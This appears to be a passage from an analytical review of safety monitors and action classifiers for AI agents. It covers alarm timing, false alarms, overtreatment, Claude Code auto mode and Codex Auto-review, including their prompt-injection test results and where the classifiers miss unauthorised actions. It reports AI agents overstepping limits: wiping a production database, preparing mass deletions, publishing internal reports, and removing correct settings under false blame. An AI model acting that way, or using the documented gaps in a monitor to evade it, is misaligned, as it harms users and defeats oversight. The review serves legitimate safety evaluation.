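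The horizon marks the last good opportunity, but an alarm before it can still come at a bad moment. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely, the script's chance of success fell and later rose again.

Most of the monitors' alarms came after the horizon for letting the robot carry on, but alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. The opportunity to save a run often passed early, so late alarms in this experiment are weak evidence against a particular monitor.

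*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for a simulated household robot that plans 50 movements at a time. A monitor predicts what the robot's cameras should show as it carries out the plan, and raises an alarm when the images differ too much from the prediction. The robot then rewrites the rest of its plan, which takes three steps, or 0.3 seconds. The irreversibility time is the point after which none of the tested repairs can restore success, so a better repair might still save the run after that point.

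Liu and colleagues then calculate lead time as

effective lead = irreversibility time − (alarm time + repair delay).

In the deleted-file example, the effective lead is negative for both alarms, which correctly shows that neither came in time. Among failing runs in which the researchers pushed the robot or moved objects, 77.9% had an alarm that came after the disturbance and early enough for a repair. The median effective lead of these alarms was 13.2 steps, or about 1.3 seconds.

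An alarm in time does not guarantee a rescue. A single use of the best repair saved 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. The monitor caught 82% of heavy disturbances in time and 71% of light ones, but only 42% of the heavy ones were recoverable, compared with 90% of the light ones. The paper counts an alarm as in time only if some repair would still work, so the detection and recovery figures must refer to different sets of runs.

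The CheckVLA study also counts outcomes over all runs. In a test of 606 starting situations without added disturbances, success rose from 61.4% to 68.9%, or one more success for about every 13 runs. Replanning at regular intervals, without a monitor or alarm, achieved nearly half of that gain, reaching 64.8%.

### Where earlier alarms do help

Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence that a delay of a few steps can matter. They restored disturbed runs to the moment of the alarm and varied only how long the repair took to start. The success rate was 55.8% with no delay, 47.6% with a delay of three steps, and 31.4% with a delay of ten steps (one second). Ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next scheduled plan gave 34.0%, slightly better than starting the repair ten steps late.

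An early alarm can also save computation on a run it can't rescue. In the deleted-file example, stopping at step 20 instead of step 45 avoids 25 wasted steps, half the run. Evaluators should report this benefit separately from rescues and subtract the work lost when false alarms stop good runs. They should also check where a claimed saving comes from. The first version of StepShield presents a projected saving of $108 million over five years as a benefit of early detection. But the projection is based on a 75% cut in monitoring costs, which comes from using cheap rules for most steps, not from stopping runs sooner.

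Timing matters most when an action can't be undone. Felicia and colleagues cite an incident in July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during what should have been a routine task. Its actions had looked harmless until then. An alarm could have prevented the loss only if it came before the deletion. After that, it could at best have limited further damage.

The amount of warning needed depends on the response. If software can block a command, the alarm only has to come before the command runs, and a warning 20 steps earlier may have no benefit and a greater risk of being wrong. A person who has to read the agent's history may need several minutes, during which a fast agent could take many more steps. Pausing the agent gives the person time to decide, but then every false alarm delays a good run.

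## Unneeded and excessive responses

A timely alarm can still lead to a response that does more harm than good. There may be no fault, the fault may be harmless, or it may be serious but fixable with a milder response. These problems have different remedies, and a simple count of harms does not distinguish between them.

### False alarms, overdiagnosis and overtreatment

Suppose a monitor watches a coding agent for commands that delete files. If it flags a command that only lists files, that is a false alarm, which a more accurate monitor would avoid. If it flags the deletion of a temporary file that nobody will need again, the alarm is correct but the fault is harmless. This is overdiagnosis, and a monitor that was better at spotting deletions would still flag the command. Any response to a harmless fault is overtreatment, and so is ending the whole run when blocking one command would have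 been enough to keep the agent from deleting the only copy of a report.

Overdiagnosis depends on what the monitor looks for. In the study by Vasudev and colleagues, the monitor predicted whether the run would fail, so every correct alarm was about a run that was going to fail. A monitor that looks for broken rules, risky commands or mistakes in reasoning can correctly detect a fault that turns out not to matter.

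Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, tried to keep harmless faults out of the training data for HiSentinel, a monitor for coding agents. A language model labelled past actions, following guidelines to check whether the problem threatened the task and whether the agent had already begun to recover. The model also had access to what happened after each action. Human reviewers still rejected 25.3% of the cases it had proposed for intervention.

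### Thyroid screening in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea started a national cancer screening programme. The programme did not cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose 15-fold in about two decades, while the death rate stayed flat. Nearly all the tumours that screening found were of a type that rarely causes symptoms during a person's lifetime.

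Almost all the patients had treatment, and about two thirds had radical surgery that left them needing replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 people who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public notes that cancers found without screening also increased, by 18.7% over the period it covers, so the disease itself may have become more common. But a rise of that size would explain very little of a 15-fold increase.

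Thyroid cancer diagnoses later fell as concern about overdiagnosis spread. According to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, they rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then dropped to 63.5 in 2015. Mortality did not rise or fall with them, although a few years is a short time to see an effect on deaths from a slow-growing cancer.

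The retreat from screening may have done harm. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, studied 434,228 patients and found that deaths from thyroid cancer rose from 0.76 per 1,000 patient-years among people diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They suggest that doctors may have missed some high-risk cases. But much of the increase could have another cause. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so deaths per patient rise even if no more people die. The researchers also followed the 2018 patients for at most two years, which could raise the rate because patients with advanced cancer tend to die early. In the studies they cite, thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling.

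### Measuring overdiagnosis in an AI system

A developer can estimate overdiagnosis by letting a random share of flagged runs continue, provided that those runs could do little harm. An agent editing a draft on an isolated computer would qualify, but one with access to customers' accounts would not. Reviewers then judge whether each flagged fault was real. They should not know how the run ended, since they might conclude from a good outcome that there had been no fault.

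Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 such runs and the developer lets 200 of them continue. Reviewers find no fault in 60, all of which end well. Of the 140 with a real fault, 80 end well and 60 end badly. The monitor's positive predictive value is 70%, but a response could have rescued only 30% of the runs. The 40% that had a real fault but ended well are overdiagnosis, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

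Some of those 80 runs may have ended well by chance. A fault that ruins half of all runs can look harmless in a single run, so a developer who can save states should continue each run several times from the same saved state. The estimate also applies only to low-stakes runs, because a deletion that does no damage on an isolated computer could be disastrous on a live system.

Detecting overtreatment requires comparing responses, so the developer can randomly assign the other 800 flagged runs to a mild or a strong one. If both rescue the same share of runs but the strong one spoils more, the strong one is stronger than necessary.

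### Repeated interventions

When an agent changes course after an intervention, its next step can trigger another intervention. Vasudev and colleagues call this a cascade. They asked an agent which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, and it immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The system intervened at once, so the agent ran a search, which triggered a second intervention. The agent then used up its remaining steps without answering.

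The agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 was especially prone to this. On the HotPotQA questions, it gave no answer in 3.3% of runs without the monitor and in 46.1% of runs with it. Some of the missing answers replaced wrong ones. Combined with the agent's success rates, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 33% of runs to between 15% and 19%. Where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as on a medical question, a developer might accept losing some correct answers to avoid wrong ones.

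Cascades were common even in runs that still succeeded. In one set of 100 questions, the monitor intervened at least three times on 78 when the agent ran on Qwen-3-8B. Only 42 of the 100 runs would have failed without the monitor, so at least 36 of the cascades were in runs that would have succeeded. The interventions turned 11 of the 100 runs from success to failure.

When interventions were timed at random, more frequent ones reduced accuracy more. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of questions correctly without interventions, 48.3% when the system intervened on a random 20% of steps, and 41.7% when it intervened on half of them.

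The researchers attribute part of the difference between agents to the rescaling of the monitor's scores, which cut interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task for GLM-4.7 but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax-M2.1. The number of interventions does not explain everything, however, because GLM-4.7 did about equally well on HotPotQA with and without the rescaling. It seems to have coped better with interruptions than MiniMax-M2.1 did.

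### False accusations

Agents often damage correct work in response to a false accusation that something is wrong with it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 365 tasks. In some tasks the agent takes over finished work, and in others it first completes and checks the work itself. The benchmark counts only runs in which the work is correct at that point. The agent then receives a claim that the work has caused a problem. It can find records that support the work, but it has no access to the fact that would settle whether the claim is true. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

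In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The setting is correct, and removing it would switch off encrypted connections to the site. After the run, a program replays 60 such connections and counts how many fail.

The benchmark has three main measures. A language model reads each run and scores the first two, which are whether the agent accepted the blame and whether it used the supporting evidence. Its scores matched those of experts in 85.0% and 88.3% of the runs they checked, respectively. The third, damage, is the share of replayed events that fail, so it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the run.

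Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). More capable models usually did less damage, but when they did damage work, it was often despite evidence that the work was sound. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in nearly 60% of those it had first cited such evidence. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that removing a setting would disable encrypted connections, then removed it.

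Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a standing instruction not to undo or delete verified work without new evidence that the agent could check itself. The second was a software gate that held back a destructive action until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request. The third was the same gate, switched on only when the recent record of the run showed signs that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

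| Remedy | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs with damage | Average share of replayed events that failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **None** | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| **Evidence rule** | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| **Gate on all destructive actions** | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| **Gate triggered by warning signs** | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

These are large effects, but every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. The researchers leave justified accusations to later work, so the remedies may also stop agents from fixing real mistakes. Agents may also react differently to a safety monitor, since the accusations in this study came from people, files and other parts of the agent's surroundings. Authority led to more damage on average than the other kinds of pressure the researchers compared, such as urgency and supposed evidence,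 which is a reason to word automatic warnings cautiously.

### Side effects outside the task

An intervention can also weaken a safety property that nobody measured. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, to make models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The steering generally worked, and the models kept most of their general abilities and still refused most openly harmful requests. But they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

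This happened even when the researchers designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Their explanation is that a jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's internal activity, so steering that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to disguised harmful ones. Similarly, they found that steering models to rely more on the documents supplied with a question made them rely more on irrelevant or misleading documents too.

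The models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), and the steering was always on rather than triggered by an alarm. Steering only flagged runs would reduce the exposure, but an attacker might learn to set off the alarm on purpose. A developer who uses steering therefore needs to test related safety properties under attack, as well as the behaviour it is meant to change.

### Strength, duration and quality

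Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor for a medical language model that turns on steering only when it detects signs of a dangerous error. The steering compares the model's next-word probabilities with those of a copy trained to make medical errors, then pushes the model away from the copy's predictions. Ant Group compared steering that stays on until the system turns it off with steering that stops after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

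| | Until released | At most 64 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Strength of steering** | 2 | 3 |
| **Wrong answers no longer judged wrong** | 25.03% | 24.30% |
| **Wrong answers changed to safe ones** | 12.58% | 11.72% |
| **Safe answers spoiled** | 1.84% | 2.53% |

The first two percentages are shares of the answers that were wrong without steering, and the last is a share of those that were safe without it. Judges could also rate an answer as uncertain, and about half of the improvement comes from answers whose rating changed from wrong to uncertain.

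Steering improves more answers than it spoils when the share of answers that would otherwise be wrong is above the break-even point, d/(r + d). This point is 6.8% for steering until release and 9.4% for the 64-token version. If 20% of 1,000 answers would otherwise be wrong, steering until release improves about 50 and spoils 15, while the 64-token version improves 49 and spoils 20. If only 5% would be wrong, both versions spoil more answers than they improve.

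The results don't show that shorter interventions do more harm, because the shorter version also steered more strongly and let the model choose among more words. Ant Group reports percentages without the numbers of answers behind them, and the difference in spoiled answers could be due to chance. The results do suggest that most of the benefit comes early. The shorter version also saves time, taking an estimated 39 seconds per request, compared with 61 seconds when both models run throughout and 37 with no steering.

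In the same results, the steering improved 30.27% of the wrong answers it switched on for and spoiled 6.78% of the safe ones. Dividing the overall rates by these figures implies that it switched on for about 83% of all wrong answers and 27% of all safe ones. Those safe answers did not need steering, though most of them were unharmed.

Steering every answer was worse, lowering the model's scores on five of six general benchmarks. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, a difference of four problems out of 60. When the monitor controlled the steering, it never switched it on for those problems, so the score stayed at 66.7%.

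With coding agents, the quality of interventions mattered more than their number. Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel, a monitor that checks each action before it runs. It can allow the action, withhold it and suggest a correction, or pause the run to ask a person for missing information or permission. The researchers tested it on 50 bug-fixing tasks, alongside SWE-PRM, a rival that comments on the agent's work every five steps.

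| | HiSentinel | SWE-PRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Interventions** | 242 | 284 |
| **Interventions judged beneficial** | 109 | 3 |
| **Tasks rescued** | 8 | 1 |
| **Tasks harmed** | 1 | 6 |
| **Tasks solved (15 without a monitor)** | 22 | 10 |

HiSentinel rescued one task in about 6 and harmed one in 50, while SWE-PRM rescued one in 50 and harmed one in about 8. The two systems intervened about equally often, so frequency cannot explain the difference.

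The researchers rated each HiSentinel intervention without looking at what happened afterwards. They judged 106 neutral and 27 harmful, yet only one task changed from success to failure. An agent can often recognise bad advice and carry on. This may be why two other versions of HiSentinel, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more real problems, solved only 17 and 18 tasks.

The size of HiSentinel's advantage is uncertain. McNemar's test gives p = 0.04 for eight rescues and one harm, but single runs also vary by chance. When the researchers changed how the monitor stored earlier calculations, a change meant only to save computing time, solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. The monitor also raised the agent's total token use by about half.

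### Choosing the mildest response that works

The mildest response is the one that spoils the fewest good runs. As the earlier comparison of warnings and undone steps showed, this is not always the one that takes the least control away from the agent. The wording of a warning may matter too. When Vasudev and colleagues removed the warning's text but kept the rest of the intervention, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 52.0%, while GLM-4.7's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. Both changes are small and could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that one warning suits every agent.

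A mild response also has to work, and the reminders that Yang and colleagues sent to coding agents did not increase the number of bugs fixed. The false-accusation study gives the clearest evidence for starting mild. Its evidence rule is only an instruction, but it achieved 92% of the reduction in damaging runs that the best gate did. For every 1,000 false accusations, that gate would prevent about 23 more damaging runs than the rule. This could justify the gate where the damage is permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database. Where a user can easily restore the work, preventing those 23 runs may not justify delaying legitimate changes.

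## Classifiers that approve or block the actions of coding agents

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex both use classifiers to approve or block the agent's actions. Each replaces a person who would otherwise approve risky actions one at a time, and each normally lets the agent continue after a block. Both companies have published detailed figures on how many dangerous actions their classifiers catch, but much less on what happens to the harmless work they interrupt.

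### How auto mode works

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the system as of March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic suspects that many people were approving by reflex. Auto mode lets a classifier decide instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

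Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. First, a language model answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and often overturns the block. The model receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the actions. That version missed the fewest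 dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### False blocks for each dangerous action caught

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It also collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

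| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 of the 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The true miss rate could be higher, because the sample contains only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. In a separate test on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak private data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

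The number of false blocks per catch depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. The next table applies its combined rates for the two stages to 100,000 checked actions.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Caught | Missed | False blocks | False blocks per catch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **1 in 100** | 830 | 170 | 396 | 0.5 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 83 | 17 | 400 | 5 |
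| **1 in 10,000** | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 48 |
| **1 in 100,000** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 400 | 480 |

The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the last column, which depends far more on the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss rate of 9% gives 4.4 false blocks per catch and a miss rate of 30% gives 5.7.

By the same method, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage removes about 8,100 false blocks per 100,000 actions but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is worth having unless missing a dangerous action is at least 780 times as bad as a false block. If one action in 100 is dangerous, this threshold falls to about 77. Someone working on a live customer database could reasonably consider a miss 77 times as bad, but someone editing a personal website probably would not.

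### From a false block to a harm

Anthropic argues that a false block sets the agent back by only a single retry, since the agent usually finds another way to proceed. If the run still ends well, the block has caused no harm. But the agent might instead give up, skip a necessary step or choose a worse method, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often any of these happens.

False blocks do the most harm in unattended sessions, because repeated blocks end the session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session would accumulate twenty false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. Three in a row may be the more common problem, because false blocks are probably not independent. An agent that tries something similar after a false block will probably be blocked again for the same reason.

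To count harms, evaluators would first need reviewers to identify the false blocks in a sample. The evaluators would then continue copies of each session from just before the false block, some with the block and some without, and compare the success rates. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a fairly similar set-up, which tests several approval systems outside Claude Code by changing only the approval step. When a system blocks a command, the set-up undoes the command and tells the agent why it was blocked. Evaluators could use it to compare how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes under each system, including one that approves everything.

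Evaluators should also count the time and computation that the classifier adds, even when the task succeeds. They should count users who get annoyed and switch the classifier off, because those users lose its protection in later sessions.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published several kinds of evidence for making auto mode the default. The most convincing is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not that it concerned permission requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode.

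| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. McNemar's test, based on the 800 commands that only auto mode blocked and the 6 that only the testers blocked, shows clearly that auto mode did better. The testers would have added little as a second check, because blocking every command that either one objected to would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

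People might be more careful with their own code than these testers were in an environment where they had nothing to lose. But the testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same. This supports Anthropic's view that constant requests wear people down.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands were wrongly blocked in the experiment, so it covers only half of the comparison. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. Other figures suggest that auto mode may also do well at letting harmless commands through. Users reject 3% of permission requests in ordinary use, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the March test. However, these rates come from different sets of actions, and a user's rejection isn't necessarily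 a mistake. A user may reject a harmless command because they have changed their mind about what they want.

A better experiment would mix the dangerous commands with harmless ones, including some that look alarming but that the user has asked for. Researchers could then calculate net benefit for people and for auto mode from the same data.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, with "serious" meaning at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

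These percentages can't show which mode is safer because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4%. These rates would match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally harmful.

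Auto mode might plausibly attract more flags. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which may mean more actions per session and so more chances for a harmless one to set off a flag. The safety systems could also have flagged a smaller share of auto-mode sessions, in which case the real advantage of auto mode would be larger than the figures suggest.

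A second problem is that auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some users avoid it when the stakes are high. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses it for ordinary work but checks each action by hand when changing live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more harm because they include more work that could cause serious harm. Drug comparisons have the same problem when doctors give one drug to sicker patients.

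Anthropic could deal with both problems by randomly assigning new accounts to start in auto mode or manual mode. It would compare serious harms per 1,000 sessions between the two groups, counting all sessions, flagged or not, and keeping users in their original group even if they later switched modes. The same experiment would test Anthropic's claim that users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Without it, the difference could be because the most active users adopted auto mode first.

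OpenAI has published a weaker comparison of the same kind. In July 2026 it investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who found that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without Auto-review. The missing safeguards quite plausibly contributed, but the statement describes a share of incidents. To calculate a rate, readers would need OpenAI to report how many sessions ran with and without the safeguards.

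### What a count of denials can show

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one denial, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure supports neither conclusion, because it doesn't separate correct denials from false ones, which could have slowed legitimate tasks.

False blocks alone could produce a figure like this. At the March rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, even if none of its actions is dangerous. Gusto's sessions may well have been longer. A higher share of sessions with denials could therefore mean more dangerous actions, longer sessions or a worse classifier.

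Descriptions of individual blocks are more informative. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. These blocks almost certainly prevented damage. They show that auto mode sometimes rescues a run, but not how often, and a company choosing examples for an announcement has little reason to include false blocks.

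Gusto could learn much more from the same records by having reviewers check a random sample of the denials. For each one, they would judge whether the action was dangerous, whether the user would have wanted it, and whether the agent still finished its task.

### An independent test with vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained far worse results for auto mode than Anthropic did. They wrote 128 requests for common maintenance jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service. Each request had a clear aim but left some doubt about which items the agent could change, how many it could affect or how risky the change was. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made or attempted 253 changes.

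Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the full counts. Claude Opus judged whether each change went beyond what the user had authorised, and people verified its judgments. The split below between checked and unchecked changes is derived from the percentages in the paper.

| | Unauthorised changes | Authorised changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Classifier blocked** | 27 | 22 |
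| **Classifier allowed** | 64 | 47 |
| **Never reached the classifier** | 51 | 42 |
| **Total** | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised changes (19.0%) and 22 of the 111 authorised ones (19.8%). On this set of tasks, blocking a random fifth of the changes would have worked about as well. Some changes bypassed the classifier, but the rates were also similar among the 160 that it checked, where it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised changes and 31.9% of the authorised ones.

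Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figures. One difference is that they counted edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows by design and which account for 51 of the 115 misses. Without these edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%, so most of the gap must have another explanation.

The most important difference is probably that the cases in this benchmark are harder. Most of the 10,000 tool calls in Anthropic's test were presumably routine, and a classifier can approve routine work without deciding exactly what the user meant. In this benchmark, authorised and unauthorised changes closely resemble each other. When Anthropic analysed its classifier's misses, it also found that the main weakness was judging consent, and this benchmark consists almost entirely of such judgments.

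The classifier seems to have responded more to how dangerous a change looked than to whether the user had allowed it. Machine Heart reports that the classifier missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the request concerned a single item and 77.6% when it concerned the widest group. It wrongly blocked 9.2% of authorised changes in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. Extra caution can be sensible in high-risk settings, but it also interrupts the work that users may most urgently need done.

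Not every unauthorised change does damage, so the 81% is not the share of damaging changes that auto mode would miss. Some of the changes would have been easy to reverse, and blocking them would have been closer to overtreatment. The figure also does not apply to ordinary use, where far fewer than 56% of actions are likely to exceed the user's authority. The study does show that Anthropic's 17% is a poor guide for people who give vague instructions. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, and only a new run of the same benchmark would show whether it has improved on these cases.

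### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second agent gives or refuses that approval based on the user's intentions and the action's likely effects.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

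In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% is not directly comparable to auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate because the two systems check different actions. Auto-review checks only actions that leave the sandbox, and it denies only 0.07% of all actions. User approval also doesn't reliably show that an action is harmless. If users approve almost everything by habit, some of the 0.9% may have been dangerous actions that they should have refused.

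The snapshot gives a rough upper limit on how common dangerous actions are. If all seven denials were correct and Auto-review catches 90% of dangerous actions, as it did in one of OpenAI's tests, there would have been about eight dangerous attempts to leave the sandbox in 10,000 actions. If only one denial was correct, there would have been about one such attempt, and the other six denials would have been false blocks.

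OpenAI reports that Codex recovers after a denial in more than half of cases. This is more useful than a count of denials because it covers what happened next. But the figure combines rescues, where Codex found a safer route after a dangerous action was denied, with cases where the denied action was harmless and finding another route only means that a needless interruption did little damage. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to report recovery separately for correct and false denials. It would also have to say whether the recovered runs completed their tasks.

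OpenAI tested safety mostly on artificial cases because dangerous actions are too rare in its ordinary traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. It denied 90.2% across a wider range of these attacks, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to deserve a denial.

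The reviewer scored 96.1% on a further test, MonitoringBench, but the test counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. That rule can reward false alarms. A reviewer that rejected 1% of actions at random would be counted as catching 63% of runs containing 100 reviewed actions. The rule also counts a run as caught if the alarm came after the damage.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, organisations and individual users can change the policy that the reviewer follows. The published error rates may therefore not apply to a company that adds its own restrictions.

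### Auto mode and Auto-review under attack

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. The testers tried each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against every model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded.

Auto mode can account for very little of this result. With the permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so auto mode can have lowered the success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, or one fewer successful attack for about every eight attempts. Auto-review therefore had by far the larger measured effect, even though more attacks succeeded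 with it in place than with auto mode. Part of that effect may come from the sandbox, which full access also removes.

The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between complete products, who cares more about how often attacks succeed than about which part stopped them. However, it doesn't show how often either product blocked legitimate work. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

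### Updates can create new errors

Developers keep revising these classifiers, and each update can cause harms as well as rescues. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of 1,000 attacks, the update would produce about 60 new catches and 18 new misses.

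Across all the attacks, including those that Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Reporting the new misses separately is good practice, but Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless actions the stronger classifier newly blocks, which is an obvious risk of making a classifier stricter. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 0.5% would add about 100 false blocks per 100,000 actions, while the fall in the miss rate would catch five more dangerous actions.

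Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool, released on 9 July 2026, gave OpenAI's reviewer new instructions. The reviewer then reportedly began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI withdrew the change four days later.

OpenAI's release note for version 0.144.2, as Vaughan quotes it, confirms only part of this. OpenAI wrote that it had restored the earlier review policy after "rolling back a prompting regression", but didn't mention false alarms, uploads or the number of users affected. Vaughan cites the faulty version's release note for the false alarms, but that note is unlikely to describe faults that users discovered later. Most of the individual complaints he lists concern a different classifier, which looks for risky cybersecurity requests. False alarms are a plausible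 reason for the reversal, but the 0.144.2 note is also consistent with a reviewer that had started to miss dangerous actions.

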